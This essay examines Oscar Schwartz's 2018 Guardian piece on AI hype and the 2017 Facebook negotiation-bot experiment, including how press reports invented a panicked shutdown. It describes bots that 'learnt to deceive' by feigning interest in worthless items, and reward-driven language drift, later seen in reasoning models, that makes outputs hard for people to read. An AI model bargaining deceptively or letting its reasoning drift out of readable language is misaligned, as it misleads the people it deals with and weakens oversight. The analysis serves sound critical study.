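# Oscar Schwartz's 2018 Guardian article on how the media misreport AI

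## What the article argued and whom it quoted

On 25 July 2018, The Guardian published "'The discourse is unhinged': how the media gets AI alarmingly wrong", an article about the reporting of artificial intelligence (AI). Its author, Oscar Schwartz, is a freelance writer and researcher in New York. According to Live Forever Club's *Oscar Schwartz*, he earned a doctorate at Monash University with a thesis on the history of machines that write literature.

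Schwartz was responding to a story from the previous summer. In June 2017, researchers at Facebook described two programs that bargained with each other in text and sometimes strayed from standard English. Several news outlets then reported that Facebook had shut down programs with a private language. Schwartz treated the episode as an example of AI hype, meaning hopeful or fearful claims that overstate what AI systems do or will soon do. His argument consists of four claims.

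1. The press turned modest research into a scare story. In getAbstract's *The Discourse Is Unhinged*, an editorial summary of the article, the sequence runs like this: specialists thought the Facebook finding noteworthy but not spectacular, the business magazine Fast Company suggested that the researchers had lost control of the bots, and other publications built the suggestion into a "Frankenstein-like tale".
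2. The pursuit of clicks and shares drives such stories, and self-proclaimed "AI influencers" help them along. The line beneath the headline, which appears in getAbstract's *The discourse is unhinged* (2018), describes these influencers as people who merely paraphrase the entrepreneur Elon Musk and cash in on the hype with low-quality pieces.
3. Inaccurate and speculative stories create unrealistic expectations, which could hold back both the field's progress and the responsible use of the technology. Schwartz attributed this worry to a growing number of researchers.
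4. Journalists do not earn enough to do the job better. Joanne McNeil, an expert on emerging technologies, makes the point at the close of the article. Tristan Greene, in The Next Web's *The future of AI journalism is less hyperbole and smarter readers* (2020), paraphrased it as the idea that journalists would write better articles if they made more money.

Schwartz's claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether reporters exaggerated the Facebook research by comparing their reports with the research itself. Their reasons for doing so are harder to establish, and the harm to the field is a prediction, which Schwartz hedged with "could".

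### Lipton's post of March 2017

Schwartz's main source was Zachary Lipton, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. Naughton (2018), in *The unhinged discourse around AI*, reprinted the passage that introduces Lipton. Lipton had watched the Facebook story turn from "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap", and he called the wider problem the "AI misinformation epidemic".

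Lipton had published a post titled *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* on his blog, Approximately Correct, in March 2017, sixteen months before Schwartz's article. He was still a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego. Schwartz illustrated the problem with the case of the Facebook paper, which came out three months after Lipton's post.

Lipton noted that Google searches for machine learning had risen nearly fivefold in five years. He thought much of this attention was warranted, since the technology was about to affect medicine, law, transport and government. But many people who knew something important was happening had no concrete idea what it was. He called this combination of interest and ignorance a "perfect storm". He argued that demand for stories far exceeded the supply of people qualified to write them. Too few academics had the talent or desire to explain their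 field, too few journalists had the technical skill to report on it accurately, and people he called charlatans filled the gap.

His evidence about clicks came from his time as a student blogger for KDnuggets, a data-science site. Articles there on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, drew about ten times as many readers as other data-science stories. Although this is one writer's recollection of one specialist site, it shows what an editor would be tempted to commission.

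Lipton promised four more posts. One would criticize the influencer industry, which he said included some real researchers with outsize reach and many self-designated experts famous mainly for having followers. He complained that IBM had published a list of AI influencers, most of whom had made no discernible contribution to AI. Another post would cover futurists, whose unfalsifiable ideas he said the press seated "at the table alongside more sober reason". The post on the press would categorize its common failures: mixing real technology with fictional technology, overstating how closely neural networks resemble brains, and offering expert opinion without expertise. The last would cover the dangers of public misunderstanding. Lipton argued that if people cannot understand what is changing their lives, voters cannot make informed decisions and a democracy cannot sensibly regulate machine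 learning or manage its economic effects. Cartoonish descriptions of string theory seem relatively harmless by comparison, he wrote, because particle physics is not about to change the job market.

Lipton added in the comments that AI coverage reminded him of how the news failed to cover the derivatives market adequately before the financial crisis, and how reporters struggled to explain the collapse even afterwards. When a reader asked how the analogy worked, he answered that misinformation makes people worry about the wrong problems, such as sentient AI, while they stay unaware of concrete ones. He listed discrimination in algorithmic decisions, the loss of jobs to technology, and the surrender of control to "mindless recommender systems that optimize only clicks", with Facebook's fake news as his example. The parallel is loose, since derivatives got too little coverage and AI, by his account,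 got a great deal of the wrong kind. It holds if the wrong kind crowds out the right kind, but he offered no evidence that it does.

Most of what Schwartz reported about causes was already in Lipton's post: the misinformation epidemic, the influencers, the hunt for clicks and the reporters who did not understand the subject. Schwartz's 2018 article added the Facebook case and an emphasis on harm to the field. Lipton's own position on that harm in 2017 was nearly the opposite. A commenter who had been a graduate student in AI decades earlier recalled that researchers had won grants by promising universal translators within ten years, and that AI got a name as snake oil when the promises failed. Lipton replied that damage to researchers was not the problem, because in the short run hype helped them. Eager start-ups paid high salaries, and there were vacancies where companies had poached professors.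 He stressed the effect on the public. Machine learning now drove cars and selected the news, so misleading people about it did social harm that it had not done when the field was "just an idea".

The fear for the field's reputation is older than either text. In *Melanie Mitchell on AI hype*, a passage apparently from the mid-1980s, Mitchell warned that press misrepresentation and salesmen's promises could make real but slow progress look insignificant beside what others had proclaimed. She quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said that people making such promises were spending science's only capital, "its good name".

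Lipton also discussed pay in the 2017 thread, but he described a different problem from McNeil's. He observed that people with a decent grasp of machine learning command enormous salaries, which makes it hard to train competent reporters and harder to keep them. Jack Clark, one of the few writers he praised, had already left Bloomberg for the AI company OpenAI. If competition from these salaries is the main obstacle, a modest rise in newsroom pay would not remove it, because newsrooms are competing with the industry they cover.

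### What Lipton's commenters objected to

Lipton described the Singularity, a predicted moment when technological change goes beyond human understanding or control, as "a quasi-religious event with no reliable definition or connection to science". Several commenters thought he had picked the easiest target. One asked him to distinguish the version put forward by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil from that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI. Kurzweil extrapolates from exponential growth in computing. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on exponential growth and concerns what a machine that greatly surpassed people would do if its goals were not the ones its makers intended. Critics, the commenter complained, conflate the two and "point and laugh at the dumbest nearby stereotype".

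Another commenter went further, calling general AI (a system with the full range of human abilities) an existential threat and saying that neither Lipton nor anyone else had "the slightest clue" how far off it was. This reader also thought that journalists mostly distinguished general AI from the narrow systems then in use. Lipton replied that they agreed on many points, which he didn't specify, and disagreed only about the extent of the misinformation. He thought that bad coverage far outweighed good but, as a third commenter noted, he had no quantitative analysis to support this.

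The objection is sound. In his plan for the post on futurists, Lipton grouped the Singularity with "ancestor simulations", the idea that our descendants are running our world as a simulation, and gave both "the flavor of mysticism". His phrase "sentient AI" has the same weakness, because the case for existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) depends on what a capable system does, not on whether it feels anything. In his defence, he was writing about popular talk, and what he heard resembled Kurzweil's ideas. Educated strangers asked him about the Singularity when he told them his job, and much of the thread under his post was about a reader's claim that technological capability was growing as a "double exponential". That makes his description of the public conversation plausible, but it is not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

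Another complaint was that AI is not the only field the media misreport. A reader from another profession suggested that AI researchers had just discovered what lawyers, doctors and economists already knew about coverage of their own fields. Stephen Downes, who writes on technology and learning, recognized Lipton's list from every branch of technology: influencers jump on a topic, non-experts spread myths about it, and journalists follow the popular icons. If they are right, more of the misreporting comes from the ordinary economics of news and less from causes specific to AI, such as Musk's imitators.

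### Other critics of AI reporting

John Naughton, a columnist for The Observer, recommended Schwartz's article in 2018 as a useful essay on "clickbait-driven inanity". He added that most of what reporters label AI is machine learning, and that they should call it that. The following year he blamed the technology giants instead. In a column he introduced on his blog as *Media credulity and AI hype* (2019), he wrote that they had crafted a narrative in which AI will on balance be good for humanity and nobody can stop it. He described this narrative as one part fact, three parts "self-serving corporate cant" and one part fantasy.

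Greene, himself a journalist, wrote his response the day The Next Web launched its AI section. He agreed with Schwartz about the Facebook coverage and called McNeil's remedy "perfectly reasonable", but thought pay was only part of the explanation. He argued that people trained as writers struggle to pick apart the work of researchers with doctorates, and that other experts are not always available to help. Meanwhile, companies such as Google and Facebook supply polished campaigns with ready-made commentary from famous researchers, extracts from papers and plain-language accounts of why the product will change everything. In his view, journalists can therefore write hyperbolic stories without malice, simply through "a lack of perspective". He also conceded that a few years earlier AI reporters "could get away with a shocking headline" followed by marketing rhetoric, which supports the theory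 that the press exaggerates to get clicks.

Investors' money gave companies a reason to cooperate. InfoQ's *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a news report on Lipton's post from April 2017, quoted a fund manager who said that a company's valuation rose two- to fivefold if it had machine learning or blockchain. But company publicity explains hopeful hype much better than the story Schwartz began with, because Facebook had no obvious interest in a story about losing control of its own programs.

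Schwartz was himself a freelancer in the market he criticised. His contributor page at the magazine The Outline lists a piece from late August, apparently of the same year, with a headline about researchers who want to build an AI that can "destroy human beings in Dota 2", a video game. Editors usually write headlines, so this is better evidence that such language was common than that Schwartz used it himself.

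Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, put more of the responsibility on researchers, who gain funding and even salary from publicity. His essay of late 2019, whose opening appeared as JPT's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, discusses recent cases. The Economist described the answers in its interview with GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, as "unedited", although a journalist had chosen each one from five candidates for coherence and humour. An economist who had praised the interview on Twitter issued a correction, but retweets of the praise outnumbered tweets of the correction by about 75 to 1. OpenAI also publicised a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out the moves and the network had learned only how to handle the cube, but many readers thought the system had learned which faces to turn. At best, the hand solved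 just 20% of fully scrambled cubes.

Marcus was right on these facts. His view of how soon the next system would arrive was less secure. He wrote that the interview made the public think conversational AI was "much closer than it actually is", and OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later. He also drew up a list of questions for reporters, starting with one that requires no forecasting: with the rhetoric stripped away, what does the system actually do, and does a "reading system" really read?

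The most systematic of these efforts was *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022). They reviewed more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the recurring faults into four groups: false comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of self-interested sources, and failure to mention limitations. In an accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they examined three articles in detail. One was a New York Times feature of about 1,500 words, published in December 2019, on Bakpax, a grading tool for schools that closed in May 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 faults in the feature, including that it relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and neglected the work teachers did to keep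 the system running. A CNN report on AI diagnosis opened with the success of the tools, although fewer than 1% of the papers in the study behind it had followed robust reporting practices.

Kapoor and Narayanan's list identifies types of error but does not measure how common each one is across the press. Some entries depend on the state of the technology. They counted it as an error to imply that AI systems might soon act without human supervision, and companies now sell software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The entries about sourcing and missing caveats are less dated. At the end of the post, they wrote that talk of AI wiping out humanity overshadows present problems such as bias and unvalidated tools. Lipton had made nearly the same complaint in 2017. A reader responded much as Lipton's had, asking whether the risk was real and how their view squared with the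 warnings of researchers such as Stuart Russell.

Other writers have reused Schwartz's headline. Kirkegaard borrowed it for *The discourse is unhinged*, a post telling software developers that media hype leads executives to waste millions on AI licences that their staff cannot use. He gave no source for the sum, and the post advertises a "Talent Hub" where companies can find AI experts to hire.

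## What the Facebook experiment did

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the paper behind the story, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to negotiate in written English. All five researchers worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, and two, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, were also at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The team chose negotiation because it takes both language and planning, and because success is easy to measure.

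### The bargaining game

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls, and must divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole collection. Every type of item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. The players exchange messages and then separately record the division they think they have agreed on. Both score 0 if their records conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

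In one game between a program and a person, the items were a book, a hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the program, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For the person, the book was worth 3 points, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The program offered the balls in return for the book and the hat. The person refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. The program replied "Ok" but then claimed the book and the hat again. The person checked that all the balls were on offer and accepted. The program scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

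Lewis and colleagues presented this game as an example of a program stubbornly holding out for maximum points. But the person's proposal would have given the person 3 points and the program 4, so both scored higher because the program held out.

### How the programs learned

Training began with supervised learning, in which a program learns to imitate examples. The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 15 cents a dialogue, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The workers held 5,808 conversations with each other, averaging 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn. A neural network received one player's values and the conversation so far, and learned to predict the next word. It also learned to predict the final division from the whole conversation. The trained program wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

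The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes. The program held 4,086 simulated conversations with a partner. After each one, the training procedure adjusted its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes. In simplified form, the credit for the word at position t was:

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the program's score in that game, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. If a program that has averaged 6 points scores 8, its last word gets a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2. Positive credit makes the program more likely to write the same words in similar situations, and negative credit makes it less likely.

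The researchers also added a planning method called rollouts, used during the negotiation. Before each turn, the program generates ten candidate messages and simulates five ways the conversation might continue after each. It then sends the message with the highest average simulated score.

### Why the wording drifted

The score depends only on how the items are divided, not on whether the messages are in English, so wording matters only through its effect on the partner. A partner that has learned from human dialogues and no longer changes will usually respond best to ordinary English. If both programs are still learning, a strange usage can catch on. One program repeats a word, the other happens to respond in a way that leads to a good deal, and training strengthens both habits. In an example from Batra that the fact-checking site Snopes reprinted, saying "the" five times might come to mean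 a request for five copies of an item. Language drift is this movement of a program's messages away from normal human usage.

Lewis and colleagues disclosed the drift in a single sentence, writing that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". To counter it, they kept the agent's partner fixed, as a program that imitated people, and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Facebook's engineering blog post, *Deal or no deal*, also described both remedies, but it put the drift more colourfully, saying the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", so the idea of a private language came from Facebook's own publicity.

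Lewis later told Snopes that the programs had started with English, but that in some initial experiments the researchers rewarded them only for achieving their goal. After thousands of conversations, the programs were using words in ways that people would not. Lewis agreed that they had, in some sense, "a simple language" that people found hard to understand. *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* (Rash, 2017) quoted a company spokesperson who said the researchers stopped this because they had not set out to study invented languages and the drift was affecting their study.

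In the best-known exchange showing the drift, a program called Bob writes "i can i i everything else" and one called Alice answers with a long string of "to me". This exchange does not appear in the paper, where every sample dialogue is in readable English. Batra's example suggests the repetition might have stood for a quantity, but neither the paper nor the blog post contains a translation.

The remedies did not remove drift completely. The researchers measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a program predicts what people write, so a lower figure means more human-like language. Perplexity was 5.47 for the program that only imitated people and 5.86 after reinforcement learning. The researchers noted that the increase might reflect new decisions about what to say rather than worse English.

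### How well the programs negotiated

The researchers tested four versions against the imitation-only program and against people. In the averages below, a failed negotiation counts as 0, and the tested program's score comes first.

| Version | Against the imitation-only program | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
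| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The full system easily beat the imitation-only program. It also outscored its human opponents, but largely because so many of them walked away. More than four in ten of these negotiations ended without a deal. The full system averaged 4.6 points against people, slightly less than the imitation-only program did. Lewis and colleagues explained that the goal-driven programs often rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked on the simulated partner, but people often preferred getting no points to giving in.

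The figures also weaken one of the paper's main claims, that programs trained by reinforcement learning outperformed supervised ones in negotiations with humans. Reinforcement learning improved the scores in completed deals and the margin against the opponent, but it lowered the program's overall average against people, with or without rollouts. Rollouts alone gave the best average, 5.2, which fits Lewis's statement to Snopes that the planning technique was the study's significant result.

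Facebook's blog post was more positive. It stated that the best program's performance "matched that of human negotiators". It mentioned that people sometimes walked away, but it did not give the rate. Most people did not realise they were talking to a bot, and the post treated this as proof of fluent English. It left out that, according to the paper, the researchers had told these people they were dealing with other humans.

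### "Learnt to deceive"

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" just by pursuing a good result, without anyone designing them to do so. They called deceit a complex skill that requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs, and noted that children learn it relatively late.

The claim was based on a bargaining trick in which the programs sometimes showed interest in an item worth nothing to them and later gave it up as if making a concession. The paper's example involved four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had any value for the program, at 5 points each. It began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats and gave up the books. The person accepted, and the program scored 10 to the person's 6. The person had objected that the ball would bring them nothing, but it was worth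 2 points to them, so they had either bluffed too or misread the values.

The researchers reported "numerous cases" of this but did not count them. They also did not test whether the programs represented anyone's beliefs. Rollouts only require predicting the words that will follow each message, and asking for "everything else" may be a common opening that the program copied from people. Still, the method could favour a misleading message over an honest one whenever the misleading one led to a higher simulated score, and the effect on the other player would be the same whether or not the program had a theory of their beliefs. It is fair to say that the programs found a misleading tactic that worked, but the comparison with child development goes well beyond the evidence.

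The claim soon reached the news. Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* mentioned deceit, and the headline of IBTimes UK's *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans* also said that the AI "started to lie".

Two days after Schwartz's article appeared, his main source criticised this kind of language in research papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) objected to "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples included "curiosity", "thought vectors" and "fear", the last from one of Lipton's own papers. They also criticised loose claims of "human-level" performance. For example, a skin-cancer classifier described as "dermatologist-level" had matched doctors only on test images similar to its training data, while dermatologists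 must handle unpredictable changes.

Lipton and Steinhardt did not discuss the Facebook paper, and "learnt to deceive" describes a result instead of defining a term, but their argument about incentives still applies. Human-like descriptions of algorithms attract press coverage, and coverage attracts investors, so researchers have a reason to write that way. They noted that a surge of interest in chatbot companies coincided with such descriptions of dialogue systems, though they could not tell which caused which. Researchers were not responsible for every misrepresentation, but Lipton and Steinhardt thought human-like language in peer-reviewed papers was probably "at least partly to blame".

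They offered selected examples and admitted that they were speculating about a rising trend. Later measurements support that speculation. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found that the share of abstracts with at least one sentence describing technology in human terms had risen from 5% to 11%. Research on dialogue systems had one of the highest rates.

### Was the drift a minor matter?

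Lewis told Snopes that the drift was "not important or particularly surprising". He was right that it was unsurprising, because other researchers had already produced invented codes on purpose. Three months before the Facebook paper, Mordatch and Abbeel placed simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks (*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, 2017). An agent's private goal might be to get another agent to a particular landmark, and all the agents shared one reward. They could send up to 20 different symbols, which had no meaning at the start, and they never encountered human language.

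The agents settled on separate symbols for actions, landmarks and one another, and combined them into messages. The symbol for "go" usually came first, since the listener could start moving before receiving the symbol for the destination. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it. Mordatch and Abbeel labelled the symbols with English words such as "GOTO" and "BLUE" for readers' convenience. Lewis and colleagues cited this work, so they knew that reinforcement learning could lead to new codes.

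Such codes can also be much cruder than the word "language" implies. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents that each had 64 symbols handled every case they had trained on but only 25.6% of new ones, because their code did not build meanings out of reusable parts. Under tighter restrictions the code did use reusable parts, and success on new cases rose to 74.4%.

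The engineers were more concerned about drift than Lewis's remark suggests. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, December 2017) returned to the same game and treated drift as one of its main problems. It warned that a program could earn high rewards with "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that were absent from the baseline model's training. That suggests a fixed partner is not a sufficient safeguard. In the original design, the same parameters controlled what to say and how to say it, so training for better deals could damage the English. Yarats and Lewis separated the two and applied reinforcement learning only to the choice of what to say. The new program earned higher rewards while keeping its language close to human usage. It repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a program trained by the older method.

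The negotiation programs only divided hats and books, and the researchers could correct the wording by changing the training, so none of this made the programs dangerous. But the drift came from a general feature of the training method, and it has recurred in systems where readable text matters more.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read those steps to check what a model is doing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model by rewarding correct answers and a set format, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an added reward for that model's successor, equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it, though coding results were slightly worse with the reward. In *On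 Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that rewarding only the final answer sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised training does. They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems and asked other models to guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For the two models that had to learn new behaviour, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The third could already solve many of the problems and showed almost no extra drift. Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift limits the achievable reward, but their definition counts a change in the answers alone as drift, even if the reasoning reads the same. They have not yet tested how much reward is lost in practice, and DeepSeek's result suggests that the loss can be small.

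## How the experiment became a story about a shutdown

The coverage that followed Facebook's blog post of 14 June 2017 expressed more curiosity than fear. The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), published on 19 June, immediately hedged its headline with "well, kinda" and described the language as mostly gibberish. The next day, Adrienne LaFrance printed a long stretch of the Bob and Alice transcript in The Atlantic, in an article that also ran as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). LaFrance asked whether it wasn't "actually terrifying" that machines were making up a language, but also explained that the researchers "had to tweak their model" so that people could follow the conversation. A Facebook spokesperson told her that garbled exchanges like this one sometimes still led to a deal.

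LaFrance consulted the linguist Mark Liberman, who posted his full answers in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). Liberman accepted the word "language" in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that the messages had the structure of a human language. He also called the system "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident", but LaFrance left that remark out.

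By 20 June, before reports of a shutdown appeared, any reporter could have read the transcript and learned that the researchers had stepped in and why.

### From "stopped it" to "shut down"

On 14 July Mark Wilson wrote about the experiment for Co.Design, Fast Company's design site, under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" Wilson quoted Batra and Lewis, and reported that Facebook chose to make its bots use "plain old English" because it wanted programs that could talk to people. A blunter line beneath the headline said that the researchers had realised their bots "were chattering in a new language", and added, "Then they stopped it." Here "it" refers to the chatter, but a hurried reader could take it to mean the AI.

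Snopes was generous in finding "nary a hint of dystopian fear-mongering" in Wilson's article, because Wilson did imagine machines that "gossip out of our earshot" and leave humanity with "no clue" what they are telling each other. But he presented this as a future trade-off for the convenience of phones that can talk to refrigerators, and he gave Facebook's actual reason for intervening.

The first distortion was small. Wilson had written that the drift was predictable and had been observed "again, and again, and again". Two days later, an anonymous reader's summary of the article on the technology forum Slashdot, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017), credited all those observations to Facebook. Some commenters brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network of the Terminator films, almost two weeks before the newspapers did. Other commenters called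 the title misleading and said the behaviour was ordinary optimisation.

Meanwhile Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had begun to quarrel. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017) is a timeline of the events from the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. On 15 July Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". On 24 July Zuckerberg, answering a question about this on a live video, called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited". Neither man was talking about the negotiation bots, but the quarrel gave editors a reason to return to a six-week-old experiment, because work from Zuckerberg's own laboratory now seemed to prove Musk right.

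By 28 July 2017, articles were reporting a shutdown. Digital Journal's undated *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* credits Co.Design and mentions a shutdown only in its headline. EEJournal's 2017 summary under the same headline says the researchers acted because the system "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand*, published on 28 July, says the AI had performed so well that "the plug was pulled".

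PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* then presents fear as the motive. It cites Digital Journal and describes what "spooked the researchers". Near the end, it also reports that Facebook wanted plain English because it was interested in bots that can talk with people. The two explanations are incompatible, and only the frightening one appears near the top.

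### The wire story

Most Indian outlets got the story from the news agency IANS. Sneha traced the links and found that IANS had relied on a Tech Times report of 30 July, which linked to an Inquisitr story of 29 July. Inquisitr, like several other sites, had copied the garbled exchange from Co.Design and built a Terminator scenario around it.

The most widely copied wording came from Tech Times. FactorDaily quoted it as saying that Facebook had to pull the plug "because things got out of hand", although the AI "did not start shutting down computers worldwide or something of the sort". The Santiago Times ran the same sentences in Chile. BroBible's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Inventing Its Own Language* quotes an unnamed "report" that calls the bots "incredibly crafty negotiators" and mentions their "faux compromise", phrases from an earlier article in The Next Web, published on 19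 June.

The agency version also described disobedience. According to Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, the new language "defied the provided codes". The reward in those runs took no account of wording, so the language had not defied anything.

IANS also got the order of events wrong, placing the incident just days after the exchange between Musk and Zuckerberg. Tracy made the same mistake in the Daily Dot article *Facebook shuts down AI after it invents its own creepy language*, which placed Zuckerberg's company in "a Terminator-esque situation" a few days after he had criticised the doomsayers. Facebook had already described both the drift and the remedy a month before Musk spoke to the governors.

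At the end of July the story reached the general press. McKay's (2017) Gizmodo article, *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, quoted one headline that began "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and another that read "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" Australia's Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", and The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots*.

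Kevin Warwick, a British robotics professor, told The Sun that anyone who thought this was not dangerous had "got their head in the sand", and that similar behaviour in a military robot "could be lethal". IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking in their own language* repeated the warning, even though it also explained that Facebook had required English because the program would later deal with humans. Warwick had no part in the experiment and was talking about hypothetical armed machines, so quoting him made the story more alarming but no more accurate.

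### What the corrections established

Batra returned from a computer-vision conference to find his feeds full of doomsday articles. In a Facebook reply on 31 July, he called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He explained that programs trying to solve a task often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward, and that invented languages were an established subfield with decades of publications. In a passage reprinted in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language* (2017), he wrote that changing an experiment's parameters was not "shutting down AI", because otherwise every AI researcher would be doing it "every time they kill a job on a machine".

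Lewis's statement to Snopes has almost the same sentence, so the two rebuttals are not independent. But Lewis was more specific about what had ended. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," he said, explaining that the researchers had stopped only the experiments in which the wording drifted.

"Shut down" is harder to call false than "panicked". Wilson told Sneha that, as he understood it, Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to speak English. He said this "probably" meant shutting them down for a moment, but that this was "where literalism is difficult". The debunkers also disagreed about whether there had been a shutdown. McKay wrote that Facebook "did indeed shut down the conversation", though not out of fear, while The Register insisted that nobody had shut down any AI and that the researchers had fixed a "software bug". McKay was right about the cause, because the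 program worked as written and the mistake was in what the researchers rewarded.

The rest of the story was wrong regardless of what "shut down" means. Nobody involved described any fear, the research continued, the events were not recent, and the programs were laboratory experiments that Facebook had never released to its users.

Corrections came quickly. Gizmodo published McKay's article on 31 July, the day of Batra's post, and The Register followed on 1 August. In *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media*, The Drum quoted the BBC's Chris Baraniuk, who wrote that the networks were adapting human language to make their exchanges more successful, not to elude their makers. The Drum named the Mirror, The Sun, The Independent and The Telegraph among the papers with alarming headlines. Within a day or two, outlets were publishing conflicting accounts, so a reader's impression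 depended on which one they read.

Lipton told The Register that the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". He said that large corporate laboratories, which were "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs", shared the blame with reporters. The Register noted that Facebook had recently advertised for an AI editor to run campaigns about its research.

The corrections also contained errors. Wilson had wrongly called the bots' training a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another learns to spot them. McKay repeated the mistake when correcting the other coverage.

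### Two decisions at The Hindu

The Hindu, a national daily in India, made both choices with the same agency story. On 1 August its Metroplus section ran the story under the headline "Facebook's AI chatbots talk in their own language, get shut down". The paper's readers' editor later reported that the Metroplus team thought the public sparring between Musk and Zuckerberg made the story worth the space.

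The editors of the main section turned down the agency's story. They asked what the primary source was, which experts the agency had cited or interviewed, and what the alarming technical development was. They discovered that the agency had done no original reporting and was passing on another website's report. Within 12 hours, technology reporters elsewhere were publishing the real story.

This comparison is useful because it involves the same newspaper, day and text, and differs in whether anyone asked where the story came from. It supports the view that copying and timing were causes, and it shows that an editor with no training in machine learning could have stopped the item. But it is one newspaper's account of its own conduct, and a features section may have different standards and deadlines from a news desk. It cannot show how often editors elsewhere asked such questions, or whether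 the hope of clicks influenced those who didn't.

The readers' editor also credited McKay with interviewing the researchers, but McKay's quotations came from Co.Design and Facebook's blog post. A call to Facebook might not have helped, since Batra never answered Sneha's email. Following the links back to Wilson's article would have been enough to remove the panic.

The role of the quarrel is less certain. The Atlantic had printed the transcript and the word "terrifying" in June, but no wave of shutdown stories followed. By late July, Musk and Zuckerberg were in the news and Co.Design had published the words "Then they stopped it". Either could have set off the wave, and the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

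### After the corrections

Corrections often left the claim of a shutdown in place. On 31 July, Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking to each other*, reproduced the opening of The Independent's story, in which Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences". In The Independent's amended version (2017), Facebook "abandoned an experiment", and a note explains that the programs were not doing the work required, but the story still runs under the same title. IANS covered Batra's complaint on 2 August, but Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*, which carried the agency's report, still referred to a "malfunction" and to Facebook "shutting down" a system.

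The shutdown claim also appeared in scholarship. Simone Natale opened *If software is narrative* (2018), an article about the stories people tell about software, with this episode as an example of distortion. Natale blamed an unclear press release, technical misunderstanding and the media's appetite for sensation, but also wrote that Facebook had issued a correction explaining why it had "shut off the project". Natale cited McKay's Gizmodo article, which contains no such correction, and Lewis had said that the project was still going. In 2021, four years after the experiment, USA Today fact-checked a viral post that repeated the shutdown claim.

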